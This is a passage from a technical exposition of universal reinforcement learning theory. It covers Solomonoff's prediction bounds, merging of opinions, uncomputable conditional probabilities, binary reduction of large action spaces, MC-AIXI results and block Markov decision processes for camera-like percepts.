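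$$d_t=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\ln\frac{\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)},$$

which is 0 if they agree and positive otherwise. If we add up the expected values of $d_t$ over $n$ cycles, the logarithms of the single factors combine into the logarithm of their product, and the inequality above limits that product:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[d_t]=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})}{\xi(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})}\right]\le\ln\frac1{w_\mu}.$$

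The right-hand side doesn't depend on $n$, so the total expected error over the agent's lifetime is finite and the expected error in a cycle must shrink to 0. The bound holds under any policy, because the policy's factors cancel from the ratio.

The total variation distance $\delta_t$ is easier to interpret than relative entropy. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions assign to the same set of percepts, and it satisfies $2\delta_t^2\le d_t$. If the true environment has weight $2^{-100}$, as it would with a 100-bit program, the total is at most $100\ln2\approx69.3$. Each cycle in which $\delta_t$ exceeds 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to that total, so the agent can expect at most about 3,500 such cycles in its lifetime.

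For passive prediction, Hutter also bounds the number of wrong guesses. If predicting with $\mu$ leads to $E$ expected errors, predicting with the mixture leads to at most $2\sqrt{EH}+2H$ more, where $H$ is the total relative entropy. With $H=69.3$ and $E=0$, the bound is 139 errors, which is the 1.4 errors per bit of program length mentioned earlier. With $E=10{,}000$, the bound is about 1,800 extra errors.

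The number of percepts could matter only in the inequality $2\delta_t^2\le d_t$. To prove it, we sort the percepts into two groups, those that are more probable under $\mu$ than under $\xi$, and the rest. The distance $\delta_t$ is the difference between the first group's probability under $\mu$ and its probability under $\xi$. Merging percepts into groups never increases relative entropy, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two percepts, however many there are.

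The choice of $\delta_t$ matters for large alphabets. Hutter's theorem uses the sum of squared differences between the probabilities, which can be tiny even for very different predictions. If one prediction spreads its probability evenly over 500 readings and the other over 500 different readings, this sum is only $1{,}000\times(1/500)^2=0.004$, although $\delta_t=1$. Hutter also notes in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that absolute differences, unlike squared differences, don't depend on the scale used to record continuous percepts.

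### Countably many percepts

None of these steps requires a finite set of percepts. With countably many percepts, the sums have infinitely many terms, but the inequality for $\xi$ still holds for each sequence of percepts separately, and grouping still reduces the last step to two percepts. We only have to check that the expected logarithm exists, and it does because the logarithm never exceeds $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ and its negative part has an average of at most 1. Hutter expected his theorems to carry over to countable alphabets by letting the alphabet grow, and to continuous ones by a similar limiting argument, but left out the proofs.

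The weight $w_\mu$ may still depend on the number of percepts. A short program can describe the thermometer in the cooling room no matter how many readings the thermometer can show. But if the probabilities of a thousand readings follow no pattern, the program has to list them, so the weight is very small.

The bound also needs a positive weight for the true environment, and only countably many environments can have one. Suppose the agent knows only that each percept is drawn independently from some fixed distribution over $N$ percepts. That distribution has $N-1$ unknown probabilities, and a prior that spreads its weight continuously over them gives no single distribution a positive weight. Hutter shows that, under smoothness conditions, the bound on the total relative entropy over $n$ cycles then grows like $\tfrac d2\ln n$ for $d$ unknown numbers. Each tenfold increase in $n$ adds about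 1.15 to the bound for a coin ($d=1$) and about 1,150 for a thousand percepts ($d=999$). With infinitely many unknown probabilities, the formula gives no bound.

### A source that no code can learn

*There is no Universal Source Code for an Infinite Source Alphabet* (Györfi, Páli and van der Meulen, 1994) shows that this isn't just a weakness of the formula. The paper is about data compression, which is closely related to prediction. A good code uses about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for a signal to which it implicitly assigns probability $p$, so the expected number of wasted bits is the relative entropy in bits. A code is universal for a class of sources if, for every source in the class, its waste per signal tends to 0 as it encodes longer blocks.

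Their theorem concerns the class of all memoryless sources on the numbers 1, 2, 3, … with finite entropy. A source is memoryless if each signal is an independent draw from the same distribution. Its entropy is the smallest average number of bits per signal that a code designed for that distribution can reach on long blocks. They prove that for any sequence of codes, one for each block length, some source in this class gives the encoded block an infinite expected length at every block length.

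We can describe a slightly simplified version of their construction with messages. The source sends a message of $k$ bits with probability proportional to $1/k^2$, and it always sends the same message of each length. A code that knows these messages needs only to encode the length, and the entropy is about 2.4 bits per signal. A code that doesn't know them faces $2^k$ candidates the first time a length occurs, and for at least half of them it needs at least $k-1$ bits. If someone has picked the messages at random, the expected number of bits is therefore at least proportional to

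$$\sum_{k}\frac1{k^2}\cdot\frac{k-1}{2},$$

which is infinite. Past data don't help, because they reveal the messages for only finitely many lengths, and the rest of the sum is still infinite. Györfi and colleagues then show that for any given codes, at least one fixed choice of messages has this effect at every block length.

This result is less damaging for an agent than it sounds. After a million signals, the probability that the next one has a new length is only about 0.0007. For any memoryless source on a countable set, the observed frequencies approach the true distribution in total variation. So if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent predicts with these frequencies, the error in its estimate of the next cycle's expected reward tends to 0. The infinite waste comes from rare signals that need extremely long codes, whereas the agent can lose at most 1 unit of reward in any single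 cycle.

### Why computable environments escape

The unknown messages in this construction form an infinite sequence. There are uncountably many such sequences, but only countably many are computable. Suppose the true sequence is computable and a 300-bit program describes the whole source. The source then has weight $2^{-300}$ in the mixture, and the mixture wastes at most 300 bits in expectation, however long the source runs. Over $n$ signals, the expected waste per signal is at most $300/n$ bits, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows.

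The countability of the environments matters here, and computability is just one way to ensure it. Györfi and colleagues report an exact condition due to John Kieffer. A class of stationary sources on a countable alphabet has a universal code if and only if there is a countable list of distributions such that, for every source in the class, the distribution of a single signal has finite relative entropy to one on the list. A countable class of sources with finite entropy meets this condition because its sources' own single-signal distributions can serve as the list.

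Restricting how often very large numbers occur can also avoid the negative result. For memoryless sources, it is enough that the logarithm of the signal has a finite average. If we number all binary messages in order of length, this logarithm is roughly the message length, so the condition means that the average length is finite. In the example, the average length is infinite because $\sum_k k/k^2$ diverges. Györfi and colleagues expect typical sources to meet the condition and call their counterexample mainly theoretical.

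### When every exact reading has probability zero

With continuous percepts, the usual rule for updating the weights of hypotheses can fail in the first cycle. Suppose a sensor returns a number between 0 and 1, and the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, readings are uniformly distributed. Under the second, high readings are more common, with density $2x$ at reading $x$, so the probability of a reading between $a$ and $b$ is $b^2-a^2$. If the sensor returns exactly 0.8, the rule yields 0/0, because both hypotheses gave that number probability 0.

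If the display cuts the reading off after a few decimals, the problem disappears, because each displayed value then stands for an interval:

| Display | Interval | Probability, uniform | Probability, density $2x$ | New weight of the second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.630 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.0161 | 0.617 |
| 0.800 | 0.800 to 0.801 | 0.001 | 0.001601 | 0.616 |

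Both probabilities shrink to 0, but their ratio approaches $2\times0.8=1.6$, the ratio of the two densities at 0.8. The weight therefore approaches $1.6/(1+1.6)\approx0.615$. With densities, we can get this answer directly:

$$w(\nu\mid x)=\frac{w(\nu)\,p_\nu(x)}{\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu')\,p_{\nu'}(x)},$$

where $p_\nu(x)$ is the density of reading $x$ under hypothesis $\nu$. Changing the unit of measurement multiplies all densities at a reading by the same factor, which cancels.

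This formula requires all hypotheses to have densities relative to the same standard, here the length of an interval. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, that the sensor is stuck at exactly 0.8, and give it weight 0.001. This hypothesis has no density relative to length, because it puts probability 1 on a single point. If the uniform sensor has the other 0.999, the display "0.8" raises the weight of "stuck" to about 0.01, and a display with six decimals, "0.800000", raises it to 0.999. An exact reading of 0.8 raises it to 1. The formula works again if we count the point 0.8 separately in the standard, alongside length.

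For countably many environments, the mixture itself can always serve as the standard. It assigns every set of histories at least $w_\nu$ times the probability that environment $\nu$ assigns, so $\nu$ has a density of at most $1/w_\nu$ relative to the mixture. Solomonoff's bound then extends to continuous percepts. If we round the percepts, the total relative entropy is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, as before. As the rounding becomes finer, this total never decreases and converges to its value for the exact percepts, so that value has the same bound.

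In the example with two sensors, if the true density is $2x$, the total relative entropy over all cycles is at most $\ln2\approx0.69$. The first prediction contributes about 0.06 to this total. Each reading multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by a typical factor of about 1.21, so after 24 readings the odds are usually around 100 to 1.

### Merging of opinions

Solomonoff's bound is about the next percept, but agents may also care about events further ahead, such as whether the sensor will ever fail. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that covers all such events at once. Suppose every event with positive probability under $\mu$ also has positive probability under $\xi$. Then, with probability 1 under $\mu$, the total variation distance between the predictions of $\mu$ and $\xi$ for the entire infinite future tends to 0. The theorem is known as the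 merging of opinions because it implies that if two observers start with different opinions but agree on which events are impossible, their predictions will converge as they see the same data.

We can sketch the proof for a fixed policy, so that both $\mu$ and $\xi$ give probabilities to complete histories. Let $Z_t$ be the ratio of the probability (or density) of the history so far under $\mu$ to that under $\xi$. If percepts really came from $\xi$, the expected value of the next ratio would always equal the current one, as in a fair game. A non-negative quantity with this property settles down to a limit $Z_\infty$ with probability 1. For any event $A$ about the future,

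$$\big|\mu(A\mid h_{1:t})-\xi(A\mid h_{1:t})\big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\,\left|\frac{Z_\infty}{Z_t}-1\right|\;\Big|\;h_{1:t}\right].$$

If $\mu$ and $\xi$ still assigned different probabilities to some future event, observing whether it happens would change the ratio. So once the ratio has almost settled, the probabilities they assign must be close.

The proof uses only ratios of probabilities or densities and doesn't depend on the number of possible percepts, so the theorem holds for real-valued readings as well as for single bits. A mixture that gives the true environment positive weight always meets the theorem's condition. The condition fails for the coin with an uncomputable probability of heads, so the predictions of Solomonoff's predictor about that coin's whole future never become accurate. Unlike Solomonoff's bound, the theorem doesn't indicate how long the merging takes.

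### What an agent doesn't learn

The probabilities in the theorem depend on the agent's policy, so the agent learns to predict only what happens under that policy. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, such results show how an agent can learn the value of its own policy. They don't show that it learns the value of other policies.

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.6. Action B always gives 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in the other, and the agent's discount is $\gamma=0.95$. If $w$ is the weight of the environment in which B is good, then trying B once and staying with the better action has value

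$$0.9\,w+(1-w)(0.05\times0.1+0.95\times0.6)=0.575+0.325\,w,$$

which exceeds 0.6 only if $w$ is above 1/13, or about 0.077. An agent that starts with $w=0.05$ always chooses A. It predicts every percept correctly and knows the value of its policy exactly, but its weights never change. If B is in fact good, the agent loses 0.3 in every cycle. More precise percepts wouldn't help, because both environments return the same percepts after A.

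*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that another method, Thompson sampling, avoids such permanent mistakes. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the example, each draw has a 0.05 probability of picking the environment in which B is good, so the agent tries B after 20 draws on average and then knows which environment it is in. In general, the value of Thompson sampling converges to the optimal value, though the agent may run experiments that AIXI would reject because they sacrifice too much expected reward.

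### Beliefs that no program can compute

So far we have assumed that the agent can calculate its new weights. A joint distribution of hidden facts and percepts is computable if a program can use fair coin tosses to generate samples from it to any precision. If the distribution is computable and the set of possible percepts is finite or countable, a program can calculate the new weights after any percept with positive probability, because each weight is a ratio of two numbers it can approximate. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) proves that this is not always possible for continuous percepts.

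A simple example shows one thing that can go wrong. Someone tosses a coin and shows the agent a random fraction after heads or a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 after tails. With probability 1, the coin landed heads if the number is a fraction and tails otherwise. But no finite number of digits reveals whether a number is a fraction, so no program can give the answer with certainty. This example is fairly harmless, because a program can be right with probability as close to 1 as we like by checking whether the number is extremely close to one of the more probable fractions.

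The main construction rules out even such approximations. It uses the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever stops. The environment secretly picks program number $n=0,1,2,\dots$ with probability $\tfrac45\cdot5^{-n}$ and then displays a number $x$ between 0 and 1. If the program never stops, all binary digits of $x$ are fair coin tosses. If it stops, one digit, determined by the step at which the program stops, is instead 0 with probability 2/3.

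To generate each digit of $x$, the environment runs the chosen program for one more step. It uses the biased coin if the program stops at that step and a fair coin otherwise, so generating $x$ doesn't require knowing whether the program will stop later.

The agent sees $x$ and wants the probability that the environment picked program 0. The density of $x$ given program $n$ is 1 if the program never stops. Otherwise it is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on whether the critical digit of $x$ is 0 or 1. If we write $a_n(x)$ for three times this density, then $a_n(x)$ is 3 for a program that never stops and 4 or 2 for one that does. Bayes' rule gives

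$$P(\text{program }0\mid x)=\frac{\tfrac4{15}\,a_0(x)}{\tfrac4{15}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}a_n(x)\,5^{-n}}.$$

We can compute the numerator, since it depends on only one program and we can write the facts about that program into our code. But the base-5 digits of the sum are $a_0(x), a_1(x), a_2(x), \ldots$, which encode exactly which programs stop. Anyone who can approximate the sum to any precision can read off these digits one by one. If $a_0=2$, the sum is at most 3. If $a_0=3$, it lies between 3.5 and 4, and if $a_0=4$, it is at least 4.5. An approximation to within 0.2 therefore determines $a_0$. We then subtract $a_0$, multiply by 5 and continue with $a_1$. So a program that computed the agent's belief to any requested precision would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

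Ackerman and colleagues show that no program can compute this belief on any set of readings with probability above 5/6. They also build a smoother version, in which the conditional probabilities are infinitely differentiable functions of the reading but still uncomputable. No single program works for every precision, though for any fixed precision some program is accurate enough, because only the first few values of $n$ matter and we could write the facts about them into the program.

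This obstacle is more serious than uncomputable maximisation, because the agent can't avoid it by settling for an ε-optimal action. To find such an action, the agent must approximate expected rewards to a requested precision, and it can't do that here if the rewards depend on which program the environment picked.

### Noise removes the obstacle

Ackerman and colleagues also prove several positive results. For example, the updated beliefs are computable if the densities of the reading are bounded and a single program can compute them for all hidden facts. The construction violates the second condition, because computing the density for every $n$ requires knowing which programs stop.

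Suppose a noisy sensor gives the reading $x=u+\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the exact quantity and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $u$ and of all the hidden facts the agent cares about. If the noise has a bounded, computable density $p_\varepsilon$, such as the usual Gaussian, then the density of reading $x$ given $u$ is $p_\varepsilon(x-u)$. The agent can therefore compute its updated beliefs about $u$ and the hidden facts, even if it couldn't have done so from an exact reading of $u$.

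In the halting example, noise blurs the digits that cause the trouble. With a Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.001, the first nine or so binary digits of $u$ visibly affect the reading, but later ones have little effect. If a program is still running after ten steps, whether it ever stops changes the density of a reading well inside the interval by less than one part in a billion. An agent that needs no more precision than this can run each program for ten steps and treat those still running as if they never stopped.

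Rounding works similarly. If the display shows only the first 20 binary digits, the agent needs to run each program only until it knows whether one of those digits is biased.

But neither method lets the agent compute its beliefs after an exact reading. The agent's computable beliefs approach the exact ones as the noise shrinks, yet no program can determine how little noise is enough for a given accuracy. If one could, combining it with the positive result would give a program for the exact beliefs, and no such program exists.

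## What does finiteness buy when the finite sets are astronomically large?

Rounding makes the percept set finite, but the set may still be so large that the agent meets only a tiny part of it. Hutter has in mind an agent at least as intelligent and complex as a human being, which receives images from a digital video camera and displays images on a monitor. He gives these orders of magnitude for it:

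$$1\;\ll\;\langle\ell\rangle\;\ll\;k\;\le\;m\;\ll\;|\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E}|,\qquad\quad 1\;\ll\;2^{16}\;\ll\;2^{24}\;<\;2^{32}\;\ll\;2^{65536}.$$

| Quantity | Size | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| $\langle\ell\rangle$, typical length of an action and a percept together | $2^{16}$ = 65,536 bits | a colour image of about 52 by 52 pixels |
| $k$, cycles lived so far | $2^{24}$, about 17 million | 19 days at ten cycles per second |
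| $m$, lifetime | $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion | 14 years at ten cycles per second |
| possible action–percept pairs | $2^{65536}$, about $10^{19728}$ | all words of 65,536 bits |

The inequality $\langle\ell\rangle\ll k$ means that the agent has run for many more cycles than there are bits in one exchange. Hutter expects no useful actions before $k$ exceeds $\langle\ell\rangle$, possibly because he restricts the rewards to 0 and 1. In $\langle\ell\rangle$ cycles, such rewards carry at most $\langle\ell\rangle$ bits, about the number needed to identify one word of that length.

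The inequality $m\ll|\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E}|$ matters most. It means that the agent doesn't live nearly long enough to try every action or receive every percept. The agent also can't make use of identical repetitions.

Today's cameras go well beyond these sizes. A 720p colour frame has $1280\times720$ pixels of 24 bits each, or about 22 million bits. This is more than $2^{24}$, so after $2^{24}$ cycles an agent with such a camera would have lived for fewer cycles than there are bits in a frame. At one frame per cycle and 30 frames per second, it would take eight and a half days from the start to reach 22 million cycles.

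### Why almost no percept recurs

Percepts can repeat even when the percept set is large, since a camera with its lens cap on could send the same black frame forever. Enough noise makes repetition very unlikely. Suppose that 100 bits of every percept are fair coin tosses, independent of everything else. Then no percept has a probability above $2^{-100}$. The $2^{32}$ percepts of a lifetime form fewer than $2^{63}$ pairs, so the probability that at least one pair is identical is below $2^{63}\times2^{-100}=2^{-37}$, less than one in a hundred billion.

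An agent that keeps a separate record for each percept would therefore find an empty record in almost every cycle. It can learn only if its hypotheses connect different percepts.

Noise also makes the history hard to compress, so the length of its shortest description grows in proportion to $\langle\ell\rangle\cdot k$. But Hutter assumes that the environment's rules have a much shorter description, even if new aspects of the world keep appearing.

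### Which theorems remain informative

Hutter is interested only in theorems that "do not degenerate" at these sizes. Several results from earlier sections pass this test and others fail it:

| Result | Where the size enters | At Hutter's sizes |
|---|---|---|
| a best policy exists | nowhere | unchanged |
| a program can find it by trying all policies | number of policies | empty in practice |
| Solomonoff's bound on total relative entropy | only through the length of the environment's program | informative if the rules are short |
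| the same bound for squared differences | each difference can be tiny | almost empty |
| guarantees that require a visit to every state | number of states | empty |

Solomonoff's bound on the number of cycles with a prediction error above 0.1 in total variation grows in proportion to the length of the environment's program. For a 100-bit program, the bound is about 3,500 cycles. For a million-bit program, it is about 35 million cycles, less than 1% of the agent's life. Above about 124 million bits, the bound exceeds the agent's whole lifetime and is therefore uninformative.

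The version with squared differences fails even for simple environments, because errors spread over many percepts hardly count. With $2^{100}$ percepts in place of the earlier 500 readings, the squared differences for completely wrong predictions add up to less than $2^{-66}$ over the whole lifetime.

A better proof can't make guarantees that depend on the number of states useful when that number is astronomically large. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, points to known lower bounds on how much exploration a Markov decision process requires. These bounds grow polynomially with the number of states, and no algorithm can avoid them unless some structure links the states.

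### The size of the search tree

Planning becomes infeasible with sets much smaller than Hutter's. In the Two Coins Game, the player guesses the number of heads, so there are three possible actions, and three percepts can follow each one. A search therefore has 9 branches per cycle and $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, after ten cycles. With sets of Hutter's sizes, it would have $2^{655360}$ branches after ten cycles.

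Most of the branches in the coin game are duplicates. If the agent knows that both coins have the same unknown probability of heads, only the number of tosses and the total number of heads matter. After $n$ cycles there are $2n+1$ possible totals, so an agent planning for ten cycles faces only $1+3+\dots+19=100$ different situations. But the agent can merge branches only because it knows this about the coins, and finite sets alone don't allow it.

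### Turning one large choice into many small ones

An agent with 1,024 actions can choose one by making ten binary decisions, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, show how to do this in any environment, even one that depends on the complete history. They place a buffer between the agent and the environment. After each of the first nine bits, the buffer repeats the last observation and gives a reward of 0. After the tenth, it decodes the bits, sends the action to the environment and returns the real percept. If the number of actions isn't a power of two, the modeller can duplicate an existing action under new labels.

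The agent now needs ten cycles for each original one. To keep the value of later rewards the same, the discount factors for those ten cycles must multiply to the original $\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.99$, this requires a discount factor of $\lambda=0.99^{1/10}\approx0.999$ per cycle, which raises the effective horizon from 100 cycles to about 1,000.

Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the highest expected sum of discounted rewards after history $h$ and action $a$, here without the factor $1-\gamma$. Majeed and Hutter prove that if the agent has sent $i$ of the $d$ bits, the best it can still achieve is

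$$\breve Q^*(h,x_1\dots x_i)=\lambda^{d-i}\max_{a\,:\,\text{code of }a\text{ begins with }x_1\dots x_i}Q^*(h,a).$$

The agent can still choose any action whose code begins with the bits it has sent. The remaining $d-i$ decisions delay the reward, which gives the factor $\lambda^{d-i}$. This delay is the same for both values of the next bit, so it doesn't affect which is better.

For example, suppose the actions 00, 01, 10 and 11 have values 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. Starting with 0 is worth $0.9\lambda$ and starting with 1 is worth $0.6\lambda$, so the agent sends 0, then 1, which selects the best action.

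A policy within $\lambda^{d-1}\varepsilon$ of the best in the binary problem is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the original one. With ten bits and $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda^{d-1}$ is 0.991, so the agent needs hardly any extra precision.

### What the reduction gains

The binary code doesn't reduce the work of a full search, because ten binary decisions still have 1,024 outcomes. It also nearly doubles the size of a table of action values. To keep a Markov decision process Markov, the modeller must add the bits sent so far to the state. Each old state then becomes 1,023 states with two actions each, so the table needs 2,046 entries for each old state instead of 1,024.

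Majeed and Hutter's gain concerns a different method, extreme state aggregation, which Hutter developed earlier. It puts histories into one state if every action has nearly the same optimal value after each of them, and then treats these states as a Markov decision process. The best policy for this simplified process is ε-optimal in the real environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of states it needs is at most

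$$\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}\;\text{ before binary coding, and }\quad\frac{4\,\lceil1-\gamma+\log_2|\mathcal{A}|\rceil^6}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}\;\text{ after it.}$$

The number of actions appears as an exponent in the original bound because histories in the same state must agree on the value of every action. With binary decisions, they must agree on only two values, but the agreement must be closer because the horizon is longer.

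For $\gamma=0.99$ the highest possible value is 100. If we allow a loss of $\varepsilon=1$, the bound for 1,024 actions falls from about $10^{6452}$ to about $7\times10^{18}$. Neither bound depends on the number of percepts, so a sharper camera doesn't raise either one.

But the numbers are still far too large to use. Even with two actions, the original bound is $4\times10^{12}$, more than 900 times the number of cycles in the lifetime Hutter has in mind. Majeed and Hutter acknowledge that any reasonable values of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ give a huge bound. They also assume that the histories have already been sorted into states, and leave combining their reduction with a way of learning the sorting to further work. So the theorem shows that a description of limited size exists, but it doesn't give the agent a fast way to find one.

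### MC-AIXI: percepts as strings of bits

Percepts can also be split into bits. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) used this to build MC-AIXI, which they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees. In each tree, the most recent bits of the history lead from the root to a leaf, which gives the probability that the next bit is 1. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have occurred at a leaf so far, this probability is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, which is 0.75 after two zeros and seven ones.

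Trees of depth up to $D$ are far too numerous to list, but the agent can compute the whole mixture recursively. At each node $n$ above the maximum depth, it averages two possibilities, that the tree stops there or that it branches further:

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,P^{\text{leaf}}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

Here $P^{\text{leaf}}_n$ is the probability of the bits seen at this node if it is a leaf, and $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the mixture's probabilities at the two nodes below it. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root, so the work per bit grows with $D$, not with the number of trees. A percept from a set of size $N$ has about $\log_2N$ bits, so the work per cycle grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

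With a single tree for all the bits, the context doesn't always determine whether the next bit belongs to the observation or the reward, so Veness and colleagues use a separate tree for each bit position in the percept. The context for each bit consists of the earlier bits of the same percept and the $D$ bits before that percept.

The agent plans by sampling possible futures from its model, spending more samples on actions that look promising. The largest test, a version of Pacman, has 4 actions and 24 bits per percept. A full search four cycles deep would have $(2^{26})^4$, about $2\times10^{31}$, branches, but the agent learned with 500 sampled futures per decision.

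### What MC-AIXI learned

The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed to play almost optimally in some of the smaller tests, without being told the rules.

| Test | Actions | Observations | Bits per percept | Cycles of experience | Search per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze (a mouse senses only nearby walls) | 4 | 16 | 9 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
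| Tiger (listen, then open one of two doors) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 9 | 19,683 | 21 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The size of the percept set doesn't determine how long learning takes. Learning Kuhn poker took ten times as much experience as learning tic-tac-toe, although its percepts are much shorter. This is probably because luck makes good play hard to tell from bad in a game where even the best strategy wins only 1/18 of a chip per round on average.

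Tic-tac-toe shows the advantage of working with bits. Veness and colleagues compared their agent with Active-LZ, an algorithm that treats each percept as a single symbol and has to go through all possible percepts in every cycle. Tic-tac-toe has 19,683 possible observations, so they couldn't run Active-LZ on it in reasonable time.

An earlier version of MC-AIXI, described in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), used one tree for all bits and needed 50,000 cycles for the cheese maze and a million for rock-paper-scissors. The two papers may not have used the same standard for near-optimal play. Veness and colleagues claim only that separate trees do no worse than a single tree and sometimes do slightly better.

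Pacman has about $10^{60}$ underlying states, and nobody knows the best policy. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

This early work used percepts that people had already reduced to a few informative bits. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. In most tests, including Pacman, its trees used at most 96 bits of history from before the current percept. With 24-bit colour images, 96 bits would cover four pixels of the previous frame.

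A later method, Compress and Control (2015), turns any compression algorithm into a way of estimating a policy's value. Catt reports that it could play simple Atari games well even with Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of algorithms behind zip files. But the computation it needs grows linearly with the number of actions, which rules it out if the actions are words or sentences.

### Does the code matter?

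The choice of code matters to AIXI only up to a constant, which is the same for all environments but can be very large. If a program of length $c$ translates between two codes, switching codes lengthens the description of any environment by at most about $c$ bits and raises Solomonoff's bound by at most about $c\ln2$. For a typical random relabelling of Pacman's 65,536 observations, $c$ is about 954,000 bits.

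A small constant doesn't make learning feasible either. Suppose a device encrypts every percept with a good cipher and a fixed 256-bit key. A fairly short program can describe the cipher and key, so the bound hardly changes. But the percepts would look like coin tosses to any learner with realistic computing power, with almost no repeats to help it break the cipher.

Even an ordinary change of interface can give an agent something new to learn. MC-AIXI received the tic-tac-toe board as 18 bits, two for each square. If it watched the game through a 720p camera, each frame would contain more than a million times as many bits, and it would have to learn to recognize the board position from the image before it could learn to play.

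The code for the actions matters in a similar way. In the example with values 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the proof assumes that the agent will choose the second bit well. An agent that still picks the second bit at random gets 0.5 on average after a first bit of 0 and 0.55 after a first bit of 1, so it learns to prefer 1 and moves away from the best action. If the actions worth 0.9 and 0.6 shared a first bit, that bit would be worth 0.75 on average and the other first bit 0.3. Majeed and Hutter note that their proof works for any code, but that the choice of code may become critical when the agent has to learn.

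### One action space for many tasks

Catt proposes deriving the code from a model that predicts which actions are likely, such as a language model. The agent sends bits to an arithmetic decoder, which turns them into text using the model's probabilities. An action with probability $p$ has a code of about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so one with probability 1/4 takes about 2 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes about 10. If the model assigns every action the same probability, the result is the plain binary code.

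Catt illustrates this with a small model trained on grandmaster chess games. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, the standard reply a6 takes 2 bits and the odd reply Nh6 takes 15. A sensible sequence of four moves takes 10 bits, and a senseless one takes 47. A search limited to a fixed number of bits therefore reaches more moves ahead along plausible lines of play.

Catt proves that the value of an action is the same whether we compute it for the original agent or at the final bit of the action's code. The proof counts the horizon in complete actions. When codes differ in length, a fixed discount per bit would favour likely actions, which have shorter codes. At 0.999 per bit, for example, a reward right after a6 would be multiplied by 0.998, and the same reward right after Nh6 by 0.985. Catt therefore applies no discount while the agent is choosing the bits of an action,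 because correcting for the different lengths would require a discount that depends on the history.

An agent that chooses its bits by tossing a fair coin takes each action with roughly the probability the model assigns it. Even random exploration is therefore sensible if the model is good, but a good action with a 100-bit code would almost never come up. An action with probability 0 has no code, so a poor model can make the best action unavailable.

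The signals 0 and 1 can serve for many tasks. If the agent averages the models for $K$ tasks, the code for a whole sequence of actions is at most about $\log_2K$ bits longer than with the model for the right task alone, or about 10 bits for 1,000 tasks. The agent can soon tell from the history which task it faces, so the same short string of bits can mean a chess move in one history and a typed command in another. Catt's argument is theoretical, and he leaves benchmark tests to future work.

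## How can an agent learn from camera images and other rich percepts?

An agent learning from a noisy camera has to treat different histories as alike. The same 22-million-bit image almost never appears twice, so the agent can't learn by recording what followed each image.

Hutter saw no obvious similarity relation that would work in all environments. In later work, some of it his own, the agent searches for a relation that suits its environment. This search can succeed only if the environment has some structure, and much of the theory is about how much structure is enough.

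### Few states, many images

Suppose a robot drives through a building with ten rooms. Its camera never takes the same picture twice, but every picture shows which room the robot is in, and only the room and the robot's action determine where it goes next. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, call such an environment a block Markov decision process. It has finitely many latent states, here the rooms, and finitely many actions. Each cycle has three steps:

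1. The environment draws an image $x$ from a distribution $q(x\mid s)$ that depends only on the current latent state $s$.
2. The agent sees $x$, but not $s$, and chooses an action $a$.
3. The environment moves to a new latent state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$.

The central assumption is that no image can come from two different states. The images therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each state, and there is a perfect decoder $f^*$ that maps every image to its state. Each block may contain infinitely many images, in which case $q$ is a density.

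Because the latest image reveals the state, the images themselves form a Markov decision process:

$$P(x'\mid x,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\,q(x'\mid s'),\qquad\text{where }s=f^*(x)\text{ and }s'=f^*(x').$$

This process is far too large for a table, but *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a good decoder reduces it to a table of latent states. With ten rooms and four actions, the table has 40 rows, whatever the camera's resolution. But the agent starts without a decoder, and nobody tells it which room an image shows.

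### Learning a decoder without labels

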